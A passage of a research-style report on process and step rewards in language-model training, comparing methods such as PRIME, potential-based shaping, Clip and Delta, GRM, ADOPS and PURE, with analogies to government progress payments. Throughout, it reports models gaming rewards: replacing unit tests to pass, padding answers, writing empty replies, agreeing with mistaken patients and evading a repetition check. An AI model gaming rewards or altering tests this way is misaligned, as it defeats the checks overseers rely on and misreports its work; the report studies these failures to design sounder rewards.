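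$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the adjusted copy gives to the token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the fixed copy, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.05. If the adjusted copy gives a token a 20% chance and the fixed copy gave it 10%, the token scores about +0.035. If the adjusted copy gives it only 5%, it scores about −0.035. The token scores in an answer add up to a score for the whole answer, and that total is what training fits to the marks.

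PRIME's scores can be negative, so adding filler doesn't automatically raise the reward the way it did with Gao and colleagues' PRM, which gave even the word "nothing" a score of 0.13. PRIME also compares each token's score with the average for other answers to the same problem.

Cui and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, once with PRIME and once with the automatic check alone. Before training, the model averaged 28.8% over seven sets of problems. After 240 training steps, it averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with the check alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, but each step took about 680 seconds instead of 531, so it took about half the time overall.

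The experiment with a fixed PRM bears more directly on gaming. Cui and colleagues first trained a PRM on 500,000 extra examples, then trained policies with and without updating it. The fixed PRM was good at telling right answers from wrong ones at first, but it got steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated PRM got better, and the policy trained with it did better than the one trained with the fixed PRM. An updated PRM that started without the extra examples did best of all.

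This is good evidence that a fixed PRM becomes less reliable as training goes on and that updating it helps. It is weaker evidence about step rewards themselves, because everything PRIME's PRM learns comes from checks on final answers. Cui and colleagues describe exact matching against known answers as an unhackable reward. For programs, however, their outcome reward was the share of tests passed, and Wong and colleagues' model defeated that kind of reward by replacing the tests. If a model could do the same during PRIME's training, the updates would mark the cheating programs as correct, and the PRM would learn to give high scores to the lines that replaced the tests.

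Another of their comparisons raises a doubt about where the improvement comes from. In one version of training, each token's credit was the final reward plus the PRM scores from that token onwards. In another, the PRM scores served only as a baseline, so the credit was the final reward minus the scores of all the earlier tokens. With $n$ tokens and scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the two are

$$R + (s_t + \dots + s_n) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R - (s_1 + \dots + s_{t-1})$$

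The first version did much better, and Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as rewards than as baselines. But the first expression equals the second plus $s_1 + \dots + s_n$, the PRM's score for the whole answer. This sum is the same for every token, so the step-by-step pattern of credit is identical in both versions. At least in this comparison, the advantage came from adding a learned score for the entire answer, which is closer to an outcome reward than to a step reward.

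### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek tried a process reward model (PRM) early in the development of R1 and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects unfolded, lists the company's reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also wrote that using a model to judge the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining this model would complicate the whole process.

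In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the company had already used a PRM to score each step of a mathematics answer. It standardised the scores and credited each token with the sum of the scores from that token's step onwards. That sum depends partly on how many steps follow, which Gao and colleagues' model exploited.

DeepSeek gave these reasons without publishing a measured comparison, so its decision shows what an experienced team concluded but not how large the problem was. *DeepSeek-R1* does include a graph of reward hacking, but it concerns a reward for the whole answer. The learned helpfulness score kept rising during training while the model got worse at Codeforces programming problems.

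Later work has answered some of DeepSeek's objections. PRIME scores every token, so it doesn't need a definition of a step, and it learns from final answers, so nobody has to judge the steps. Retraining its PRM takes extra time but no extra labels. PRIME's results also suggest that DeepSeek's claim that a PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking is too strong, at least for a seven-billion-parameter model trained for several hundred steps with a reliable check on the answers. For a fixed PRM, the evidence still mostly supports DeepSeek.

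Other researchers have made the step scores matter less. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a method by Zou and colleagues that averages a fixed PRM's scores over an answer and mixes the average with the mark for correctness to produce a single reward, given at the last token. Among correct answers, the average helps to separate good ones from lucky ones. Researchers call this process supervision, although the policy is rewarded only at the end, much as it was in Palandye and colleagues' experiment.

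At the start of 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that the leading models relied mainly on verifiable outcome rewards and that dense rewards had not yet meaningfully improved those models. Companies publish little about how they train their current models, so it is hard to tell how much that has changed.

### What is missing for open-ended chat

Evidence about step rewards is most limited for ordinary conversation, where researchers cannot check the final result as they can in mathematics and programming.

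*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argued for more detailed rewards in chat because a single score is a poor guide for a long answer. If one answer contains a false claim and another contains an insult, people struggle to agree on which is better overall. It is more useful for them to mark where each fault occurs, so that training can reward or penalise that part of the answer. Like the argument for step rewards in reasoning, this argument is about the information a reward provides, and it leaves open whether a policy would learn to exploit the more detailed scores.

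*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) trained a reward model to score segments, stretches of text that each express a complete idea. This gives feedback more often than one score per answer, without splitting an idea across several scores as token scoring does. The experiments used one training algorithm and one collection of dialogue-like prompts, and tested the models on instruction-following benchmarks.

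Higher benchmark scores don't show whether a model is gaming its reward. Researchers would need to look for over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. DeepSeek's helpfulness graph shows this for whole-answer scores. No published experiment seems to have trained one chat model on segment scores and another on whole-answer scores, using the same human judgements, and then had people rate both models' answers throughout training.

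Without that experiment, it is hard to predict which would be worse. A segment reward might catch a false sentence that a reward for the whole answer would miss because the rest is charming. It might also reward extra segments, as Gao and colleagues' PRM rewarded extra steps. PRIME's remedy of updating the reward model isn't available here, because it would require human judgements of each new batch of answers.

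Wong and colleagues compared dense with sparse rewards only in the programming environment, but their other two training environments show that whole-answer rewards are easy to game in free text. In one, the model wrote short biographies and earned a score that combined the number of facts, the proportion that were true and the overall quality. It learned to add many facts, and the proportion that were true fell. In the other, it answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis. Agreeing with a doctor's reference answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with a mistaken patient earned 0.5. The model learned to agree with patients, even though the correct answer would have earned more.

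Step scores may also be unreliable outside the subjects they were trained on. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained process reward models (PRMs) with step labels for mathematics and only final labels for everything else, then used them to pick the best of 64 answers. On mathematics, the PRMs consistently beat outcome reward models, which were trained on final labels alone. On science questions and programming, the advantage disappeared or reversed, depending on the size of the PRM. The project therefore used only outcome reward models to train policies.

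The table sets out the comparisons. A dash means that the study gives no measure of gaming for that reward.

| Task | Reward | Gaming seen | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| School reading (Fryer) | $2 per book read | – | No clear effect, except a gain of 0.173 standard deviations for English speakers |
| School tests (Fryer) | Money for test scores | No rise even in the paid scores | No effect |
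| Maternity care (Mohanan and colleagues) | Following guidelines | – | Less haemorrhage |
| Maternity care (Mohanan and colleagues) | Patients' health | – | Similar reduction, at four times the payment |
| Programming (Wong and colleagues) | All tests passed | Replaced the tests in every unmonitored run | Slightly lower than with per-test credit |
| Programming (Wong and colleagues) | Share of tests passed | About the same level, slightly later; two runs broke down | Slightly higher |
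| School mathematics (Palandye and colleagues) | Share of correct steps | Possible padding; 22% valid reasoning | 63.7% |
| School mathematics (Palandye and colleagues) | Final answer | Shortcuts; 40% valid reasoning | 53.8% |
| Mathematics and programming (Cui and colleagues) | Final check plus updated token scores | PRM became more accurate | 41.0% |
| Mathematics and programming (Cui and colleagues) | Final check plus fixed token scores | PRM became less accurate | Lower than with updates |
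| Mathematics and programming (Cui and colleagues) | Final check only | – | 36.9% |

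## Making step rewards cancel out or stay bounded

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained program almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for getting closer. At first they didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. On each lap it collected reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while going back.

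Suppose a program steering a bicycle earns 0.01 for each metre it moves closer to the goal, and it rides in a circle 60 metres across. It then earns about 0.6 on every lap, however many it has already ridden. If it also lost 0.01 for each metre it moved away, the gains and losses on each lap would cancel, and it could gain only by ending up nearer the goal than it started.

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to an outcome reward to speed up learning. The bicycle circled because of the formula that turned distances into rewards. The distances were accurate, so a better measurement wouldn't have stopped the circling.

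### Paying for changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised the bicycle's repair in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, known as its potential. When an action leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, the step reward is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in nearly all language-model training. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This holds even if the scores are badly wrong.

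The reason is easiest to see when $\gamma$ is 1. Over an attempt that passes through situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the step rewards add up to

$$\big(\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each score in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer also sets the final score to zero, the step rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total is the same for every attempt that starts from the same situation, so the step rewards can't change which of those attempts has the highest return.

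Suppose the city scores the payroll project at 0 to begin with, 0.3 once the design is approved and 0.6 once the records are transferred. The firm then writes an unnecessary report, which leaves the score at 0.6, and the project ends.

| Point in the project | Score | Reward if the city pays the score | Reward if the city pays the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | – |
| Design approved | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
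| Records transferred | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Unnecessary report | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| End (score reset) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Total** | | **1.5** | **0** |

Each further report would add another 0.6 to the first total and nothing to the second. Neither total includes the reward for a working system, which is added in both cases.

The reset at the end is essential. In the train-ticket example, the agent kept its 0.25 for reaching the payment page, so training favoured choosing the first train on the list, which never led to the right ticket. If the agent must give back the 0.25 at the end, choosing the first train earns 0 on average and checking the timetable earns 0.05, so training favours checking the timetable.

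When $\gamma$ is below 1, the formula also penalizes delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching a situation with a score of 0.6 earns 0.54. Moving on a step later subtracts 0.6, which discounting shrinks to 0.54, so the two cancel. An agent that stays there instead loses 0.06 at every step.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any step reward that doesn't have this form, there is some task in which adding it changes the best policy. A designer who knows the task well may find another step reward that is safe for it, but a designer without that knowledge can rely only on this form.

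Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's reward for improvement works for the same reason, with the expected result as the score. In their analysis, the rewards for each option add up to its final result minus the result expected at the start, which is the same for every option.

### Advances that come out of the price

US government progress payments work similarly. They cover part of a contractor's costs during the work, but they are advances on the price and don't add to it. *Financing Government Contracts*, a lawyers' guide by Chierichella and Gallacher, describes such financing as "self-liquidating". FAR's *Part 32* defines liquidating an advance as recovering it by reducing a later payment for accepted work.

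Under the standard contract clause, FAR's *52.232-16 Progress Payments* (2021), each progress payment brings the total advanced up to 80% of what the contractor has spent so far. When the contractor delivers something and sends an invoice, the government deducts 80% of the invoice or the whole outstanding advance, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a firm agrees to make ten machines for $100,000 each, and each costs it $90,000:

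| Event | Government pays | Advance still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has spent its first $400,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Firm delivers one machine | $20,000 | $240,000 |
| Firm spends the other $500,000 | $400,000 | $640,000 |
| Firm delivers eight machines | $160,000 | 0 |
| Firm delivers the last machine | $100,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **$1,000,000** | |

The firm ends up with exactly the agreed price, the same million dollars it would have received later without advances. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 32* (2026) sets a higher rate, 90%, for small businesses with Pentagon contracts.

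FAR's *Subpart 32.5* adds a correction for projects heading for a loss. In its example, a contractor with a $3 million contract has spent $2.7 million and needs another $900,000 to finish. The price covers only 83.3% of the $3.6 million total cost, so the government counts only 83.3% of the costs so far. This limits the advances to about $1.8 million instead of $2.16 million.

This correction addresses the problem that a firm can do better by stopping halfway. The firm in the example needs another $900,000 to finish. If it had delivered nothing yet, it would have $1.2 million of the price still to earn with the correction, but only $840,000 without it. The correction depends on an honest estimate of the remaining costs, so the clause requires the contractor to keep that estimate up to date and lets the government check it.

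Progress payments can be harder to recover after a failure than potential-based rewards. In AI training, the formula subtracts the step rewards at the end of every attempt, whether or not it succeeded. A contractor that defaults owes the government the outstanding advance but may have no money left to repay it. The clause therefore makes the government the owner of the parts, materials and unfinished work under the contract.

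A contractor can also gain from receiving progress payments sooner, even though they add nothing to the price, because under FAR, agencies can't charge interest on them. Agencies are expected to get a lower price or better terms instead. In language-model training without discounting, however, a reward has the same value at any point in an attempt.

Progress payments are also based on spending, which can rise without any progress. To limit this risk, FAR requires officials to reduce the payments if the outstanding advance exceeds the fair value of the undelivered work. A step reward has to follow progress more closely, because its only purpose is to show the model which actions are worth repeating.

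### Clip and Delta

For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and a process reward model (PRM) can supply the potential by scoring that text. The designer could then reward each step for how much it changes the score. Gao and colleagues used different formulas to bound the total reward, because their model had learned to pad its answers when step scores could add up without limit.

Let $p_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of an answer with $K$ steps. The first formula, Clip, sets a threshold $\eta$ and pays

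$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Clip gives no reward to a step that scores above the threshold and takes reward away for a step that scores below it. In the padded answer from Gao and colleagues' experiment, the word "nothing" scored 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, writing it a hundred times would subtract 37 from the return instead of adding 13. The empty heading "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, would earn zero, so Clip would neither encourage nor discourage more lines like it.

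The second formula, Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

This looks like potential-based shaping, but the sign is reversed. Delta pays the earlier score minus the later one, so a step loses reward when the next step scores higher. The total is

$$(p_1 - p_2) + (p_2 - p_3) + \dots + (p_{K-2} - p_{K-1}) + p_{K-1} = p_1$$

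which is the score of the first step. Suppose an answer has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. Delta pays 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9. Adding filler in the middle would leave the total at 0.9, but a more impressive first line could still raise it.

Delta's reversed sign makes more sense given that training credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones. From step $k$ onwards, the differences add up to $p_k$, so each step before the last gets credit for its own score and the final result, regardless of later steps' scores. A model can't make an early step look better by writing filler after it. But a filler step with a high score still gets credit for that score, so the PRM's mistakes can still affect what the model learns to write.

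Both formulas prevented the collapse. On MATH, the small model's accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Success reward only | 30.58% |
| With raw PRM scores (after the first pass) | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% |

Even with both formulas, the improvement over the success reward alone was less than one percentage point. Gao and colleagues also tried the combination on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, where it usually did slightly better than the success reward alone. So the formulas stopped the PRM from doing harm and may have made it slightly useful.

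### Step rewards that can't change the ranking

The total under Delta depends on the first step, so Delta can still change which answer has the highest return. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) proposed two formulas that cannot do this.

The first is a version of a method called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). It subtracts the answer's average step reward from each of its step rewards:

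$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

For example, if a PRM gives four lines +1, +1, −1 and +1, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted rewards are +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5. They add up to zero, as they would for an answer of any length. Computing the average requires the whole answer, which the model has already written by the time training starts.

The second method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), treats right and wrong answers differently. Let $P$ be the sum of an answer's step rewards, and let $P^*$ be the highest such sum among the right answers, or zero if that is higher. A right answer also earns 1 for its result. Over a whole answer, ADOPS replaces $P$ with

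$$\max(P,\, P^*) \;\text{ if right} \qquad\qquad \min(P,\; 1 + P^* - \epsilon) \;\text{ if wrong}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Each right answer then has a return of $1 + P^*$, and no wrong answer can get closer to that than $\epsilon$.

Suppose a model has written two right answers and one wrong one with a lot of padding. Their returns, including the reward for a right result, would be:

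| Answer | Sum of step rewards | Return with no adjustment | Return with GRM | Return with ADOPS ($\epsilon = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Right, longer | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong, padded | 12 | 12 | 0 | 5.99 |

Forbes and colleagues tested the formulas on about 84,000 recorded answers to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects. Each line of reasoning had a label of +1 for good or −1 for poor. For each formula, they found the answer with the highest positive return to each question and checked which answers matched it. The table gives the results as percentages of all the answers:

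| Recorded answers | Unadjusted labels | Delta | GRM or ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and ranked top | 7.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Right but not ranked top (false negative) | 44.8% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Wrong but ranked top (false positive) | 3.2% | 13.5% | 0 |
| Wrong and not ranked top | 44.6% | 34.2% | 47.8% |

Delta seems to produce more false positives than the unadjusted labels, but much of the difference comes from ties. Many answers tie for first place under Delta because it leaves only the first line's label, while unadjusted sums vary widely enough that few answers tie. Among top-ranked answers, 30% were wrong with the unadjusted labels and 21% with Delta. The 44.8% of false negatives is also less serious than it looks, because it includes right answers that lost only to another right answer with more good lines.

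Gao and colleagues' formula suggests where Delta's false positives came from. For an answer of several lines, the return is the first line's label (1 if good, −1 if poor), plus 1 if the result is right. A right answer with a good first line gets 2, a wrong answer with a good first line gets 1, and a right answer with a poor first line gets 0. A wrong answer can rank highest only if none of the recorded answers to that question had both a good first line and the right result. In many of these cases, there may have been no right answer to prefer. Training on them would still teach the model to write good first lines for wrong answers.

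The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from the algebra, since neither formula lets a wrong answer's reward equal a right one's. They confirm that the formulas behave as proved, but Forbes and colleagues didn't train a model with either, so the test doesn't show how much a model would learn from the adjusted rewards.

The two formulas could train a model to behave differently. Suppose a model can write the padded wrong answer every time. When it tries to solve the problem properly, it succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise writes a short wrong answer with a step-reward sum of 1. With ADOPS, trying properly earns 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 on average, while padding earns 5.99. A model that was always right would earn 6, so the best policy is unchanged, but at this stage training would favour padding. With GRM, trying properly earns 0.4 on average and padding earns 0.

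### Taking the lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, bounded the total in another way, with a method they call PURE. Researchers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its weakest step. Cheng and colleagues used the same rule for training, so an answer's return is its lowest step score:

$$G = \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

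Training credits this score to the weakest step and to every step before it, because the earlier steps led to the weak one. Later steps get no credit, since they didn't affect the minimum.

Suppose an answer has four steps, and the third contains a mistake. Before any comparison with other answers, the two methods give this credit:

| Step | PRM score | Credit when scores are summed | Credit with the minimum |
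|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 (mistake) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the step rewards are summed, even the mistake gets positive credit, because a good step follows it. Using the minimum instead makes training discourage the mistake and everything that led to it.

Ordinary training software adds rewards up, so Cheng and colleagues reweighted the scores to make the sum come out close to the minimum:

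$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives more weight to lower scores, and a small $T$ makes the difference much larger. At $T = 0.1$, the value they used, almost all the weight in the example goes to the score of −0.5.

They trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, even in a run that also rewarded correct final answers on some problems. By step 80, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score on five test sets had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The PRM gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem, and the model learned to write those remarks without solving the problem.

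The minimum kept training stable for much longer. But when the PRM was the only reward, the model still began to game it at step 270. The PRM reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model wrote replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its scores couldn't reflect that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used only the PRM.

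Tiwari and colleagues' model had ended up with a similar empty reply under the same rule. To give the model a reason to solve the problems, Cheng and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers on a randomly chosen 10% of them. This gave the best average on all three models:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
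| Final answers to all problems | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM only, with the minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM with the minimum, plus final answers to 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with a PRM also matched the accuracy of the run with final answers alone in about 30% as many training steps. PURE is one of the better results for step rewards, because the model did slightly better even when the PRM replaced nine-tenths of the known answers.

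However, Cheng and colleagues report the best version of each model saved during training, so the PRM-only scores don't include the damage done after gaming began. The 53.3% also depends heavily on one small test, the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition. The model with mixed rewards scored 82.5% on it, and the one trained on final answers scored 60%. On the other four tests, their averages differed by less than one point. But for the other two models, the mixed reward led by more than three points on those four tests, so the advantage probably isn't just luck.

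Even with the minimum, a small change to the formula could bring back gaming. Cheng and colleagues at one point judged whether an answer did better than others in its group by subtracting the group's average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step answer loses 1.0 and a one-step answer loses 0.1. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, as Rahman and colleagues' model had done under a different formula. Subtracting the average once per token, and dividing by the maximum length allowed instead of the answer's own length, removed this bias.

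### When training doesn't reach the best policy

A proof that the best policy hasn't changed doesn't establish whether training will find that policy, or how quickly. Many training methods for language models give every token in an answer the same credit, based on the answer's total reward. Under these methods, step rewards that always add up to zero have no effect. They can help only when training gives different steps different credit.

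Potential-based shaping remains safe in that case, as long as each step's credit is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final reset, a step taken from situation $s_t$ gets

$$R - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward. Whatever the model writes next, the same $\Phi(s_t)$ comes off, so a wrong score can't make a bad next step look better than a good one. But this also limits what the scores can teach. They serve as a baseline, an estimate of how well the attempt was going, and a good baseline makes learning steadier without adding any new information about which next step is better. Methods that look only a few steps ahead can learn more from the scores, but inaccurate scores can also mislead them.

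GRM doesn't have the same protection for single steps. Suppose the first line of an answer is labelled −1. The model can then write two lines that the PRM wrongly labels −1 and reach the right answer, or two lines labelled +1 and reach a wrong one. In the right answer, every label equals the average, so the adjusted step rewards are all zero and the second line gets credit of 1 for the result. In the wrong answer, the average label is 1/3 and the adjusted rewards are −4/3, +2/3 and +2/3. The second line gets credit of 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, more than in the right answer, even though the wrong answer's total reward is zero.

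The extra credit can never exceed 2, however many good-looking lines the model adds, so it creates a much weaker incentive to pad than an unlimited sum would. But this limit applies to whole answers, and training may act on parts of an answer.

Cui and colleagues' experiments with PRIME suggest that full cancellation hurts performance. The version that used the PRM's scores only as a baseline did much worse. That version assigns exactly the same credit as potential-based shaping with the running total of the scores as the potential. Some of the benefit of a PRM may therefore come from its score for the whole answer, which shaping cancels.

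There is better evidence from robots. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, built step rewards from a robot's own earlier attempts. They trained a model to tell apart the situations and actions that occurred in successful and in failed attempts. The reward at step $h$ is

$$r_h = r^{\text{out}} + \lambda \cdot \text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log \frac{w_h^+}{w_h^-}\right)$$

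where $r^{\text{out}}$ is the outcome reward, $w_h^+$ and $w_h^-$ measure how common the current situation and action were at that step in successes and failures, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the step reward. The clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If an action was four times as common in successes, the logarithm is about 1.4 and the robot gains reward. If it was four times as common in failures, the robot loses the same amount.

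These rewards don't cancel out, but Tsao and colleagues proved that they still preserve the best policy when each action always has the same effect. Under that condition, a robot that once succeeded from a given point can succeed from there again. The method roughly doubled the learning speed of one large pretrained robot model. Real robots don't fully meet the condition, but in many cases the method let them learn tasks that they failed to learn from the outcome reward alone. A step reward can preserve the best policy and still help a learner a great deal, at least when the learner can collect both successes and failures.

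All these methods take the outcome reward as given. Wong and colleagues' model earned full marks by replacing the tests for its programs, so replacing the tests was one of the best policies under the outcome reward. It would still have been one with potential-based shaping. Tsao and colleagues' method would have counted those attempts as successes and rewarded the steps that led to replacing the tests.

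Cheng and colleagues ran into this kind of fault when they doubled the weight of the PRM scores in one run with mixed rewards. At step 361, some very long, repetitive answers began to pass the final-answer check, and by step 365 training had collapsed. They tried giving such answers a reward of zero, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition test didn't detect.

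## Checking the work before the reward is final

A well-designed step reward can't make up for a final check that the model can replace, as Wong and colleagues' model replaced its tests. Buyers of roads and weapons face the same problem when a contractor can make bad work look finished, and they mainly deal with it by inspecting the work before they pay in full. Some of their safeguards carry over to AI training almost unchanged, but others depend on things that only people and firms have.

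### Milestones that have to mark real progress

The US government tries to keep worthless events off a milestone list from the start. Under FAR's *32.1004 Procedures*, each event that triggers a payment must be an integral and necessary part of the work, and officials must be able to verify it easily. Signing the contract and the passage of time don't qualify. Each payment must match the value of its event.

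Some of this wording comes from a review of what officials had been paying for. For the Department of Defense's *DoD Internal Assessment of Performance Based Payments* (2005), a working group sampled contracts that used milestone payments in fiscal year 2004 and found these faults:

| Fault | Share of contracts |
|---|---|
| At least one event that took no meaningful effort | 10% |
| Payment for signing the contract | 6% |
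| Payments out of proportion to progress | 6% |
| Payment for the passage of time | 4% |

The effortless events included attending the kickoff meeting and giving the attendees a copy of the minutes. One contract paid 40% of its price for a bill of materials (a list of parts) and another 20% when assembly started. This is some direct evidence that milestone lists were padded and front-loaded, although the review doesn't report whether the contractors or the officials suggested the events.

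The group wanted the regulations to warn against back-loading as well as front-loading. The final rule was based on its recommendations and added the passage of time to the events that can't qualify for a payment (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2005-016, Performance-Based Payments*, 2007).

Even after the rules improved, the DoD Inspector General judged most of the payment events in its 2013 audit inappropriate. The working group had found clearly defined events in every contract it sampled, while the later auditors found that more than half of the schedules lacked them, so the two reviews probably applied different standards. Still, a rule about events only works if someone applies it, and the Pentagon's own audit agency had helped choose the events in just 4% of the contracts in the 2005 sample.

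In AI training, the nearest counterpart is a step reward tied to a checkable event, like the automatically checked milestones for agents that operate phone apps. A designer can ask FAR's questions about any step reward, namely whether the event is necessary for success and whether a program can confirm that it happened. This safeguard transfers well where such events exist. The empty heading "Understand pattern" from Gao and colleagues' experiment is much like attending the kickoff meeting. The designer can also ignore the warning about back-loading, at least as far as cash is concerned, because a model doesn't need money to keep working.

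Buyers can also check bid prices for front-loading before they sign. Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, quotes a rule that describes some bids as so unbalanced that they amount to an advance payment. Agencies may reject unbalanced bids but don't have to. For federally funded roads, the Federal Highway Administration's *Bid Analysis and Unbalanced Bids* (1988) tells officials to evaluate the price of each item. That is difficult when the official estimates are unreliable, as the Texas resurfacing bids showed.

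In AI training, the designer, not a bidder, sets the reward for each step. The designer can check these rewards before training by comparing the most that a failed attempt could collect with the least that a successful one would. Gao and colleagues' settings fail this check because a few high-scoring steps could earn more than a correct result. The check takes only minutes, but it doesn't show which steps the scorer overrates, and setting a reasonable reward for a step doesn't help if the model can fake the step.

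### Holding back part of the price

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) caps milestone payments at 90% of the contract price, so the buyer holds at least 10% until delivery. In construction, money the buyer holds back from each payment until the job is done is called retainage.

A tenth is often too little to keep a contractor at work. The payroll firm that front-loaded its milestones could gain by quitting after collecting 80% of its price, which is well within the cap. So the government also relies on its right to reclaim the money if a contractor defaults.

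Holding back more of the payment raises the firm's costs, because it has to borrow. One commenter on the 2007 rule said that contractors wouldn't agree to milestone payments if these fell too low. Another said that if officials had to justify paying less than 90%, as was proposed, they would probably inflate the value of the events to avoid the paperwork. The government didn't adopt the requirement, but the objection is a reminder that the payer's own staff can game a payment rule too.

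The retained money is due when the work passes a final acceptance test, so retention works only as well as that test. The city, not the payroll firm, should write the test and keep the test cases secret until delivery. Verifiable rewards are acceptance tests too, so the model shouldn't be able to read or change them.

A warranty extends the test beyond acceptance. If the payroll system breaks down at the end of the tax year, the firm must repair it for free. Like Safelite's rule that installers redo broken windshields unpaid, a warranty works only if the fault shows up in time and the firm is still there to fix it.

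A model can't be made responsible for repairs, so the closest equivalent is to test its work for longer before giving the reward. For example, a designer could run a payroll program written by a model through a simulated year. The longer test takes more computing time, but the model doesn't need the reward sooner. Once training has used a reward, the designer can't simply take it back. If a fault appears later, the surest remedy is to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and train again.

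### Step rewards that depend on the final check

Retention and acceptance have a closer counterpart in outcome gating, which gives credit for steps only when, or only to the extent that, the final result passes a check. In its strictest form, the return could be

$$G = R\,(1 + \alpha\,\bar{s})$$

where $R$ is 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails, $\bar{s}$ is the average step score and $\alpha$ is its weight. A wrong answer then earns nothing, however good its steps look.

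The drawback is that when every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is zero, and those are the problems where step rewards are most useful. Three methods from 2026 therefore give failed attempts some credit for their steps while trying to keep the final check decisive.

*VeriGate* uses step scores only when the final check can't tell the attempts apart because all of them failed. If some answers to a problem pass and others fail, training compares them by the final check alone. If all of them pass, the process reward model (PRM) also stays out of it. If all of them fail, each token in step $j$ of answer $i$ gets the credit

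$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)} \qquad\text{with}\qquad c_{i,j} = r_{i,j} + r_{i,j+1} + \dots + r_{i,S_i}$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the PRM's score for the step and $S_i$ is the number of steps in the answer. $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums over all the steps in the group. This is close to the reverse of the strict gate, since step scores now count only among failures. But it has the same purpose: good-looking steps can never lift a wrong answer above a right one to the same problem.

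The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on six sets of problems. Averaging its published scores over the six sets gives:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final check only, standard training method | 24.8% |
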